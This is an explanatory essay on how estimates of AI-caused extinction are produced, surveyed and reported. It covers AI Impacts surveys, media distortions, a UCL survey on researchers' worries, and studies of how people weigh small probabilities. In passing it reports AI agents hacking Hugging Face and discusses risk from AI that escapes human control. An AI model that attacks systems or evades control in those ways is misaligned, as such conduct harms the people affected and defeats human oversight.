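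Extinction through losing control of AI can't be likelier than extinction from AI in general, because it is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Yet the median answer to the control question was twice as high. AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that this might be noise between two small groups, or that people judge a specific story as likelier than a vague one. Noise was plausible with 311 answers, but the same gap appeared in 2023 with almost 2,000. The means then differed by 3.2 percentage points, which by a rough calculation is 2.7 times the standard error and so hard to attribute to chance. Mentioning a loss of control seems to raise people's answers, and the best-known version of the statistic probably comes from the wording that produced the highest ones.

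### The objections, and Katja Grace's replies

Critics objected first to the response rate. If 17% of researchers reply, and the worried ones are more likely to reply, the survey will exaggerate how worried researchers are. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in *FAQ*, a long answer to such criticisms, that the rate was normal. According to AI Impacts, the 2023 survey reached 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) answered at least one question. Grace cites an analysis in which surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect a response rate of about 10%.

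A sample can be biased even when the response rate is normal, so Grace's other evidence matters more. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid people to take part, which should have attracted some people without strong views. About 95% of those who started answering finished the survey, so few can have quit in protest at the questions on extinction. The most persuasive evidence is that people who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Campaigners would not have described themselves that way, so they can't have produced that number.

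The share of people giving at least 10% is more vulnerable to bias in who replied. In 2023 it was between 41% and 51%, depending on which of the three direct questions people answered. If, for illustration, researchers who held that view were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share would be between about 26% and 35%, which is still a lot of researchers but not half.

The differences are bigger when the people answering came because of the topic. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard University audience, asked nearly the same question as the general one before the event, gave a median of 50%, ten times that of the AI researchers. The paper attributes the gap partly to self-selection, and also to changes in wording and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. The AI safety leaders who answered a similar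 question in February 2026 were in between, at 25%.

Critics also complained that only 149 and 162 people had answered the two widely quoted questions. Grace replies that this was deliberate. AI Impacts had more questions than people would be willing to answer, so it gave each question to a random part of the sample. A smaller random group makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it. With 162 answers, a share of about half could be off by eight percentage points either way. Two kinds of question mentioned extinction in 2023, and 97% of respondents answered some version of one and 95% some version of the other.

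Complaints about the wording are harder to answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He read the 2023 questions and declined to take part, because he thought many came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and some required people to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist. The long-run question does require that assumption, so the 38% who gave 10% or higher on it were judging only a world in which somebody builds such machines. The general and control questions don't make that assumption, and a larger share gave 10% or higher on those.

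Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He objected that it asked about extinction without naming a mechanism or saying what the AI could do and when. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation. She pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and suspected that junior researchers were the most likely to reply.

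Scientific American also reported unease about funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace answers that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please any one funder. She adds that much of the money goes to the respondents.

Grace sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, but she thinks they refute the belief that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. That seems right. The survey is good evidence that many researchers take the risk seriously, though not that the risk is 5%.

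### How news outlets told the 2023 survey

AI Impacts published the 2023 results in January 2024. Scientific American described the headlines that followed as variations on the claim that researchers think there is a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity. Gizmodo reported that a survey of "the leading AI scientists" put at 5% the chance that AI would "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". That wording combines two questions, because the 5% came from the general question, while the people asked about losing control gave a median of 10%. Gizmodo also left out disempowerment, so a reader would think the whole 5% referred to extinction.

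BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* reported that more than 1,500 researchers put the chance of extinction at 5%. The 1,500 probably comes from the long-run question, on which 57.8% of 2,704 people, or about 1,560, gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. If so, the site reported everyone who answered 5% or more as having answered 5%.

IFLScience called 5% the "mean prediction", but the mean was 16.2% on the general question and 14.4% on the version limited to 100 years. The site also repeated a slip by Grace and colleagues, who wrote in one place that up to 51.4% of respondents estimated "a greater than 10% chance" and in another that these people gave 10% or more. Only "10% or more" can be right, because if 51.4% had answered above 10%, the median answer would also have been above 10%, and it was 10%.

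Scholars make similar changes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of possible harms from AI, gives the mean of 14.4% as researchers' "extinction risk within 100 years", although the question also covered permanent disempowerment. It then lists famous estimates, including Paul Christiano's 46%, which also covers futures in which people survive.

Some reports were accurate without being much longer than the inaccurate ones. TIME (2024) wrote that a majority of respondents saw at least a 5% chance of "human extinction or similarly severe outcomes". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty, kept the "e.g." before "human extinction" and the condition that AI first outperforms people at every task, even though a more alarming number would have helped its case.

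News reports can also present old survey answers as new. When the study appeared in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in 2025, the trade publication PYMNTS reported in *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* that researchers had released it that month. The answers were two years old, and AI Impacts had already run another survey.

### Newer numbers

The commentator Richard Hanania cites what he calls a survey from December 2024, in which the median probability researchers gave for "extinction or extreme disempowerment" was 10%. A quarter of them gave 1% or less, and another quarter gave 25% or more. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything and that a non-expert can learn little from it.

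The answers may be older than Hanania thought. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced a report that came out at about that time and contained new charts of the 2023 answers. Hanania's median is the same as that of the 2023 control question, and his quartiles are close but not identical. AI Impacts did run a survey in 2024, but Grace still listed its results as "coming soon" in *FAQ*. Until AI Impacts publishes them, it is safer to treat Hanania's quartiles as evidence of how widely researchers disagree than as evidence that their median has risen from 5% to 10%.

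Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the general question word for word to 241 models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the 1,321 researchers. Kauk found references to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of the models' explanations, and he thinks the models are probably echoing what people have written, including published polls. He warns that they may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among people. Someone who asks a chatbot for the risk will probably get an answer near 10%, with almost none of the disagreement that the surveys recorded.

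### The 3% from University College London

A different number began to circulate in 2026, when *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reported that only about 3% of AI researchers were most worried about existential risk. The team, at University College London, had emailed 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. The team thought AI Impacts had undermined its own findings by treating researchers as people with special knowledge of the future. Its own survey asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", instead of asking for a probability.

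Of the 3,718 people who wrote something, 3.4% (about 126) gave an answer that the team classed as existential risk. Malicious use was the most common concern (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). Hype also worried more people (5.1%) than existential risk did.

The 3.4% for existential risk depends partly on how the team categorized the answers. It used 51 labels and kept existential risk separate from "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). Together these five labels cover at most 12% of answers, since one answer could have up to three labels. That would put them above malicious use, but other worries can be grouped too. By the team's count, nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. However the answers are grouped, most researchers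 named something people do with AI rather than something AI might do by itself.

This survey also had a low response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues put it at 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey, while Grace puts it at 4%, counting only the invited people whose answers the team used. AI Impacts counted anyone who answered at least one question, so 7.6% is the fairer figure to compare with its 15%. The London team offered no payment and acknowledges that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply.

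The team called the 3% a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks and concluded that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology". The answers support that conclusion as a description of what was on researchers' minds in mid-2024, two years before AI agents hacked Hugging Face. They don't show how likely researchers thought extinction was, because nobody asked them that.

Even so, the finding soon became a claim about whether researchers worry at all. The team's own article for a wider audience, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answered its title question with "Our survey suggests not". The headline of an anonymous blog post, Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse*, went further, although the line beneath it correctly said that almost nobody ranked existential risk as their top concern.

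### Why 3%, 5% and "half" can all be true

The 3% is the share of people who name existential risk as their greatest worry. The 5% is the median probability given in answer to the general question. "Half" is the share of people who gave a probability of at least 10% on the control question.

If 100 researchers answered as the people in these surveys did, their median answer to the general question would be 5%, and more than 40 of them would give at least 10%. On the question about losing control of AI, 51 would give at least 10%. If each had to name the one thing that worries them most, three or four would name existential risk.

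This can happen even if every individual is consistent. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance thinks it probably won't happen, and she may be more worried about fake videos, which she sees every day and expects to get worse.

Someone who compares risks by expected deaths would find her answers strange. A 10% chance of losing eight billion people is 800 million expected deaths, far more than fake videos are likely to cause. Either many researchers don't worry in proportion to expected deaths, or they don't entirely mean the 10% they write down. Sandman would favour the first explanation, since he thinks people struggle to keep in mind that something is both terrible and unlikely. Critics such as Dietterich, who doubts that most respondents do a careful risk analysis, would favour the second. The surveys can't show which is right, because no group of researchers answered both AI Impacts'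 questions and the London team's.

### The kinds of change

| Kind of change | Original | What it became | Effect on the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption becomes finding | 0.1% a year, assumed for a discount rate | an "estimate", then a fact in The Atlantic | raises the apparent risk |
| Respondents become the whole field | about half of 162 people | "half of AI researchers" | makes the figure seem more certain |
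| Median becomes a shared answer | the middle of answers from 0% to 100% | "researchers think there is a 5% chance" | hides the disagreement |
| "Or similarly bad" disappears | extinction or permanent disempowerment | Gizmodo's "wipe out humanity" | raises the apparent risk of death |
| Greatest worry becomes any worry | 3.4% name it first | Intelligibberish's "only 3%" who worry | lowers the apparent concern |

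Writers can also misreport a median as a share of respondents, because both are percentages. "The median was 5%" easily becomes "only 5% of researchers expect extinction", which confuses a probability with a share of people and makes concern look rare when at least half of respondents gave 5% or more. Writers can correctly report a median of 10% as "half of respondents gave at least 10%", as long as they keep "at least".

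The changes went in both directions, giving writers the 3% to play down the danger and "half" to play it up. Journalists weren't always the first to alter a figure. The Global Priorities Project wrote "estimate" in its pull-quote, Grace and colleagues wrote "greater than 10%" in their paper, and the London team put "Our survey suggests not" in its title. A reporter who copied any of these accurately would still have misinformed readers.

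## Why do precise extinction numbers attract headlines?

Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" was very bad news, included a figure, and came from someone who ought to know. An editor might run a story for any one of these reasons, so the figure may matter less than it appears to. Researchers have measured the effects of some of these features separately, mostly with stories unrelated to extinction.

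### Bad news

Between 2013 and 2015 the website Upworthy, known for stories that spread on social media, tested its headlines by showing visitors different ones for the same story, chosen at random, and counting the clicks. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 of these trials, covering about 54,000 headlines that visitors saw 205 million times. They used a standard dictionary to count the positive and negative words in each headline.

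In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes. Visitors clicked on an average headline 1.39% of the time, so one more negative word would raise that to about 1.42%. A typical headline appeared about 3,800 times and got about 52 clicks, so the extra word would add roughly one click. Other features of a headline can matter much more. In one trial, the most successful headline for a story had more than four times the click rate of the least successful headline for the same story.

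Robertson and colleagues also predicted that words expressing fear would attract clicks, but raising the share of such words by one standard deviation cut the odds of a click by 0.7%. The same increase in words expressing sadness raised the odds by 0.7%. They suggest that people read in private but share in public, and that fear may matter more for sharing, as earlier studies had found. That would fit the September 2026 story, which began with posts on X. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* adds that if people prefer to share negative articles, journalists have a reason to write more of them.

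Upworthy is an imperfect guide to serious news because it specialised in clickbait, and its headlines became less effective over the two years as readers got used to them. Robertson and colleagues also measured the effect of emotional words, not numerals, so their results don't show whether a figure like "10%" would have attracted readers.

Interest in bad news extends beyond one American website. Soroka, Fournier and Nir (2019), in *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*, recorded people's bodily reactions to real video news in 17 countries on six continents. They doubt that American journalistic habits can explain why news is negative all over the world, and think that people pay more attention to bad news. According to the University of Michigan's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content*, average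 heart rate variability and skin conductance were higher during negative stories. But the difference was not statistically significant in every country, and it varied so much between individuals that the researchers thought good news must have a large audience too.

*Manufacturing Pessimism* reviews research that found that editors favour stories about events that are very negative, very large and unexpected. Extinction meets the first two criteria, but the idea is familiar from decades of films in which machines destroy humanity. The number was probably the unexpected part, because few readers would have guessed that a safety researcher at a leading company put the chance above one in ten.

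### Exact figures and round ones

A precise figure can also make a speaker seem more knowledgeable. Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer tested this in two experiments published in 2014. In the first, 187 undergraduates read other people's numerical answers to ten questions and judged how confident each person had been. Someone who answered "2,611 miles" seemed more confident than someone who answered "2,600 miles", as InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more trust from clients* (2013) reported. In the second, 163 people played a price-guessing game in which some audience members suggested round figures such as $60 and others exact ones such as $63. When the players chose whose advice to take in later rounds, they preferred those who had given exact figures.

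The volunteers were judging how confident people seemed, not how much they knew. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* warns that a charlatan could exploit this by adding digits.

*How numeric advice precision affects advice taking* (Loschelder, 2020), a later study of 195 people, tested whether people follow advice more the more exact it is, or whether too much exactness backfires. The results favoured the first prediction, although an extra digit did not always make the advice more influential. People who took more of the advice also tended to rate it as better.

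Zhang and Schwarz (2013) explain the influence of exact numbers by the rules of conversation. Listeners assume that cooperative speakers are only as exact as their knowledge allows, so they take an exact figure as a sign of knowledge. If they doubt the speaker's expertise or honesty, the exactness stops influencing them.

These experiments do little to explain the appeal of "more than 10%", a round figure that, judging by their results, should sound like $60 rather than $63. Hubinger would have sounded more certain if he had written 11.3%, but less honest to anyone who knew how little he had to calculate from. The exact figures in extinction stories often measure something else. Readers of The Atlantic's car-crash comparison could easily have taken the exact crash figure as a sign that someone had worked out the extinction figure just as carefully.

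People don't always trust a speaker less for admitting uncertainty. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) ran 12 studies in which 17,615 people made predictions, such as sports results or deaths from COVID-19, and could then switch to an adviser's forecast. In all but one study, people relied more on the adviser when the forecast included a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true answer, though the difference was not always statistically significant. A range of scores isn't the same as a range of probabilities, but the result suggests that Hinton lost little by saying "10 to 20%" instead of 15%.

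### A number instead of a word

Hubinger could have used a word instead of a percentage. "Unlikely" and "a 20% chance" mean about the same to most people, but "unlikely" makes a listener think of the event not happening, while "a 20% chance" makes them think of it happening.

Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, tested whether forecasters seem more credible when they use numbers instead of words. They asked 258 Americans and Canadians to imagine consulting a financial adviser, who told them that a stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially, that it had "about a 20% chance" of doing so, that it was "likely" to, or that it had "about a 70% chance". The participants then learned what the stock had done and rated the adviser. For the low forecasts, the adviser who had said 20% seemed more credible than the one who had said "unlikely" if the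 stock had risen, by 0.96 standard deviations, but less credible if it had fallen, by 0.80. For the high forecasts, the wording made no difference.

A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 12% could accurately be reported under the headline "AI unlikely to kill everyone in next decade, says researcher", but few people would share that story. Quoting the percentage lets an editor lead with the catastrophe and still be accurate. The experiment also suggests that if humanity is still here in 2036, people who said "unlikely" may look wiser than those who said "10%", even if they meant the same thing.

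Using numbers adds less to a forecaster's credibility before the outcome is known than after. Collins and Mandel note that in the earlier experiments they were following up, forecasters who used numbers seemed about as credible at that stage as those who used words. So the advantage of "more than 10%" in September 2026 probably came more from its reference to extinction than from readers finding it more credible.

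A percentage also gives reporters material for follow-up stories, because they can rank it against other people's percentages or ask another expert whether it is right. The BBC asked Hinton about Hubinger's figure and CNN asked Amodei for his own, and both exchanges became stories. Revisions make news too. Dan Hendrycks described his own change of mind as "from 20% to above 80%", which is more newsworthy than a statement that someone is still very worried.

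### Who is speaking

Higher probabilities don't always attract more attention. Amodei's 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" caused far less alarm in 2025 than Hubinger's "more than 10%" did a year later. Hubinger named a worse outcome, and the summer's hacks had primed the public. The speakers' positions also differed, since people expect chief executives to make large claims about their products, whereas Hubinger was criticising his own employer.

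When someone says something that could hurt his own interests, listeners have less reason to suspect a hidden motive. Hinton has a different advantage, a Nobel Prize, which a reporter can mention in a headline without explanation.

It is less clear that either man's expertise covers the question. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the research institute RAND, thinks it doesn't. He says such predictions look like expert forecasts but are "better understood as prophecies", because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction. *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), a Los Angeles Times column by Michael Hiltzik, quotes the remark with approval. If Vermeer is right, a percentage makes these predictions seem more authoritative than they are, though leaving it out wouldn't make the underlying belief any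 better founded.

### Warnings without a probability

The one-sentence statement on extinction that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023 gave no probability or date. It still made news around the world, and both the New York Times and the BBC put "extinction" in their headlines. It drew attention because of who signed it, including Hinton, Bengio, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Fewer people would probably have signed if the statement had included a number, because those who put the risk at 1% and those who put it at 50% couldn't have agreed on one.

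An extinction warning can make headlines without a number if enough famous people sign it. But the story is hard to repeat, because the warning has no estimate that could rise or fall, and a reporter who returns to it can add only the names of signatories.

The Doomsday Clock has the opposite properties. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded by researchers who had worked on the first atomic bombs, has published the clock since 1947. The closer the clock is to midnight, the closer the magazine's experts think humanity is to destroying itself. In January 2026 they set it at 85 seconds to midnight, four seconds closer than the year before and the closest ever.

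The Doomsday Clock's setting of 85 seconds to midnight is a number but not a probability. In 1991, as the Cold War ended, the clock stood at 17 minutes to midnight, twelve times as far away, but that does not mean the danger is now twelve times greater. The clock also has no time frame, because there is no date at which midnight is due.

The Doomsday Clock works very well as news because every January there is a new setting to compare with the last one and with the record. Until 2020 the Bulletin gave the time in minutes or half-minutes. Since then it has used seconds, which lets it announce much smaller changes. In 2025 it moved the clock by a single second, and that too made headlines around the world. No measurement could justify a difference of one second, so the precision can't reflect knowledge, but it lets the Bulletin set new records without the clock reaching midnight.

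Anthropic's prospectus, which describes the company to potential investors, provides a third comparison. In it, the company warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but gave no probability. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, changed "existential" to "extinction" in her headline, a narrower and more frightening word. Other reporters counted the pages or words devoted to risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* refers to the 335-page filing that Anthropic made public on 26 October 2026. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risks, against 15,600 in the filing of Meta, which owns Facebook. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, working from a Reuters report on an earlier draft, gave 80 pages out of 261, against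 38 out of 277 for the rocket company SpaceX.

The length of a list of risks is almost no guide to how likely any of them is. Reporters used it anyway, which suggests that they wanted a number more than a probability. A controlled test would compare the same warning from the same people with and without a figure, but these three cases differ in many other ways. Still, they suggest that a warning can get its first headline without a figure, and that a figure helps most with later ones.

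### Who gains from a frightening number?

Newsrooms gain readers from these numbers, though evidence from Upworthy suggests that each negative word in a headline adds fewer readers than people often assume. Campaigners gain attention, but the numbers can also weaken their case, because people may respond to "more than 10%" by saying that humanity will probably survive.

Companies are the most disputed case. Critics argue that a firm which says its product might end the world also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and that investors will pay for such a product. Hiltzik calls this "doom-bragging". The argument became stronger in 2026 because Anthropic had filed confidentially in June, three months before Coxon and Hubinger posted, for a stock market listing that it hoped would value it at about $2 trillion.

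Hiltzik offers two other readings of the prospectus. Anthropic may have thought it prudent to mention fears that were already widespread, especially since Amodei had voiced them himself and leaving them out would have raised more questions. Or the company may have wanted to distract investors from its finances, which included an operating loss of more than $8 billion in the previous year on revenue of $4.6 billion.

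The marketing theory fits Coxon badly. He had left before any of his shares vested. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he joined a protest outside its headquarters and called for a ban on self-improving AI, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reported. Hubinger still worked for the company, but his post criticized its safety work, so marketing seems an unlikely motive for him too.

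The prospectus has a more ordinary explanation. US law lets investors sue a company that leaves a material risk out of such a document, so lawyers include nearly everything they can think of. Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. But this explains the length of the list better than its contents, since few companies, if any, had ever told investors that their product might lead to human extinction, according to the Reuters report. A company that takes the risk seriously has to disclose it, but that duty doesn't show that the company's belief is sincere, and a required warning could still impress investors.

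Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed, and they closed at $97.17 on the first day, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). The warning didn't put buyers off, but the sale doesn't show why. They may have taken it as evidence of a powerful product or may equally have skipped it as legal boilerplate, and one analyst thought that some were afraid of missing out.

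Marketing is a better explanation for why a company might tolerate talk of extinction than for the figure of "more than 10%". Anthropic declined to comment on the September posts, Amodei refused to give CNN a percentage four days after them, and the prospectus contained none, so the company passed up good opportunities to use the figure to sell shares. Proof of a commercial motive would be a reason to distrust the speaker, but it would not change the size of the risk.

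### How much of the coverage is about extinction?

Hiltzik wrote that autumn that almost every news website and cable show had taken up the subject. Counts from earlier years suggest more modest coverage. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language news articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the 16,312 that described some harm or risk and to sort them into one or more categories of harm.

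| Category of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The existential share comes to about 1,180 articles, less than 3% of all the AI articles collected. This overstates the coverage of extinction, because the category also includes loss of control, AI-driven wars and AI that works against human interests. The existential share was slightly higher in right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in left-leaning ones (6.8%), and higher in Europe and the Middle East (9.0%) than in other regions.

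Two of the researchers classified 1,060 harms by hand and found that GPT-4o had put about 15% of them in a plainly wrong category. The researchers kept only the categories in which GPT-4o had found at least 70% of the cases they had found themselves. They could also read only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, mainly because of paywalls and dead links, so newspapers that charge for access are probably under-represented.

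*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second study by the same team, covers 12,385 articles from six countries over the same period. A fifth of the American articles mentioned risks from "AI system safety, failures, & limitations", a much larger share than in the team's first count, but this category also includes chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break. Left-leaning American outlets mostly wrote about such shortcomings, while right-leaning ones concentrated on extinction and loss of control. A reporter who used the fifth as a measure of extinction coverage would be repeating the Gizmodo mistake.

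Both counts stop almost two years before Hubinger's post, so they can't test Hiltzik's impression of 2026. They also don't measure how many people read each article. The theme is old. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) cite an analysis of 30 years of New York Times coverage that found growing concern about losing control of AI and growing hopes for medicine. Their own study combined millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with interviews with 57 AI professionals. They found that whether to slow AI down or speed it up was part of one of three main debates about the technology.

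Extinction took up little space in the news before 2026, even if bad news and big numbers attract editors, because reporters had no new cases of it to cover. Lost jobs and faked videos are also bad news, and reporters can find new cases of those every day. Until something like the Hugging Face attack happens, a reporter who wants to write about extinction again needs a new speaker or a new number.

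## How do people understand a small chance of a vast loss?

A reader who sees "more than 10%" in a headline has to combine a probability with an outcome. The textbook way is to multiply them, so a 10% chance of extinction deserves ten times as much concern as a 1% chance. Experiments show that people rarely respond in proportion to the probability. Some suggest that readers will react too strongly to a figure like 10%, and others that they will hardly react at all.

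### Extra weight for small chances

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect theory*, proposed that people choose between gambles as if low probabilities were higher than they are, which may help to explain why they buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Thirteen years later, Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the idea a formula. It replaces each probability p with a decision weight:

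w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

If g is 1, the weight equals the probability. If g is somewhat below 1, people give too much weight to low probabilities and too little to high ones. The median estimate of g for losses was 0.69.

For a 10% chance, 0.1^0.69 is 0.204 and 0.9^0.69 is 0.930. Their sum, 1.134, raised to the power of 1/0.69 is 1.200. Dividing 0.204 by 1.200 gives 0.17, so a 10% chance of a loss counts like a 17% chance.

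| Probability of the loss | Decision weight | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.84% | 8.4 |
| 1% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| 10% | 17% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 45% | 0.9 |
| 90% | 77% | 0.9 |

A 10% chance is a hundred times as large as a 0.1% chance, but it carries only about twenty times the weight in people's decisions. Someone who weighted the chance of extinction this way would worry too much about either figure and see too little difference between them.

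Tversky and Kahneman fitted the formula to the choices of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. A computer showed each student a gamble and a series of sure amounts, and the student said which they preferred. The median student treated a 1% chance of losing $400 as equivalent to a certain loss of $14, although the expected loss was $4. The formula worked reasonably well for probabilities between 5% and 95%, so the first two rows of the table are extrapolations. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether.

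The formula may not apply well to news about extinction. The students were choosing between gambles, whereas someone reading about extinction usually has no choice to make. The largest loss was $400, and Tversky and Kahneman expected people to be cautious about small chances of loss only if the outcomes were not extreme. The computer also told the students the exact odds. People would rather bet on an urn whose mix of coloured balls they know than on one whose mix is unknown, and an expert's guess about extinction is more like the second urn.

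A decision weight describes how much a probability affects a person's choice, not how likely the person thinks the event is. A student who pays to avoid a 10% risk as if it were 17% still thinks the risk is 10%. The formula therefore doesn't predict that readers of Hubinger's estimate will think extinction more likely than he does.

Ars Technica's *The science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020) reported that a repeat of the 1979 study reproduced its basic findings, including that people make very different choices about gains and losses. Most people, for instance, would rather take an 80% chance of losing $4,000 than lose $3,000 for certain. Many of the effects were weaker than in the original, so the distortion may be smaller than the early results suggested.

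### Rounding down to zero

The opposite error is to treat a small chance as no chance. In insurance experiments, people offered little or nothing to cover a risk below some threshold, but far more than the expected loss above it. In another study, 90% of people said they would not wear a seatbelt if the chance of dying was one in four million per trip. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes both findings in *Probability Neglect* (2002), and thinks people often ask only whether they are safe or unsafe.

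Sunstein thinks a person can sensibly ignore a risk of 1 in 500,000, but a regulator responsible for 200 million people should expect that risk to harm 400 of them. Ignoring a small risk of extinction is more dangerous, because everyone faces it at once and nobody would survive to learn from the mistake. If eight billion people each ignore a 1 in 500,000 chance of extinction, together they are ignoring 16,000 expected deaths.

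People also give rare events too little weight when they learn about them from experience. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students in Haifa choices between gambles for real money. Half read the odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid before choosing.

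In one problem, students chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who had read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had learned them by pressing buttons. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

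Most students stopped sampling early, after a median of 15 presses. Small samples often miss rare events, and in 78% of cases the students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students whose samples underrepresented the loss took the gamble, but only 6 of the other 13 did. Recent results also mattered more than earlier ones. The second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of the final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

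Critics replied that people might underweight rare events because of bad luck in sampling, not because they weigh what they have seen incorrectly. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, described this objection and argued that sampling does not fully explain the underweighting. A later review by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, also describes systematic differences between choices based on description and on experience.

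The dispute hardly matters for human extinction, because nobody can have experienced it, however high the risk. Someone who judges the danger from experience will therefore put it at about zero.

### When the outcome is frightening

Sunstein calls a more extreme pattern "probability neglect." When an outcome arouses strong emotions, he argues, people concentrate on how bad it would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. He claims only that probability matters much less than it should, not that it stops mattering altogether.

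His main evidence comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people to imagine an experiment that might end in a painful but harmless electric shock, and how much they would pay to avoid taking part. Others faced a possible $20 penalty instead. The median payments were:

| Outcome | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
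| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People paid 18 times as much to avoid a near-certain cash penalty as to avoid a 1% chance of one. Prospect theory's 1992 formula gives those two chances weights of about 95% and 4%, a ratio of roughly 24, so it fits these payments fairly well. For the shock, people paid only 1.4 times as much. Sunstein and Zeckhauser, in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, point out that prospect theory gives no reason to expect the weights to change so much with the nature of the risk.

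If people felt about extinction as they did about the shock, a headline giving a 1% chance of it would alarm them almost as much as one giving 99%. The shock study is weak evidence for this, though, because each person saw only one probability, and most people can't judge what a 1% chance of a shock is worth without something to compare it with.

Rottenstreich and Hsee also tested pleasant outcomes by asking 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss, but when there was only a 1% chance of getting it, 70% did. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated the experiment with 7,218 people and found that 51% chose the kiss when the prize was certain and 47% when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction. The page on *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* in FORRT's catalogue of replications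 lists this as the only attempt to repeat any of the paper's experiments, and as a failure.

*A shocking experiment* (2007) had people choose between gambles with real shocks instead of imaginary ones. It estimated a weighting formula similar to those from earlier studies of money, and concluded that people distort probabilities in the same way whatever they stand to lose. Real shocks should arouse at least as much emotion as imaginary ones, so this is evidence against the idea that emotion makes people ignore probability. But the participants chose between gambles instead of setting a price, which may have made them pay more attention to the odds.

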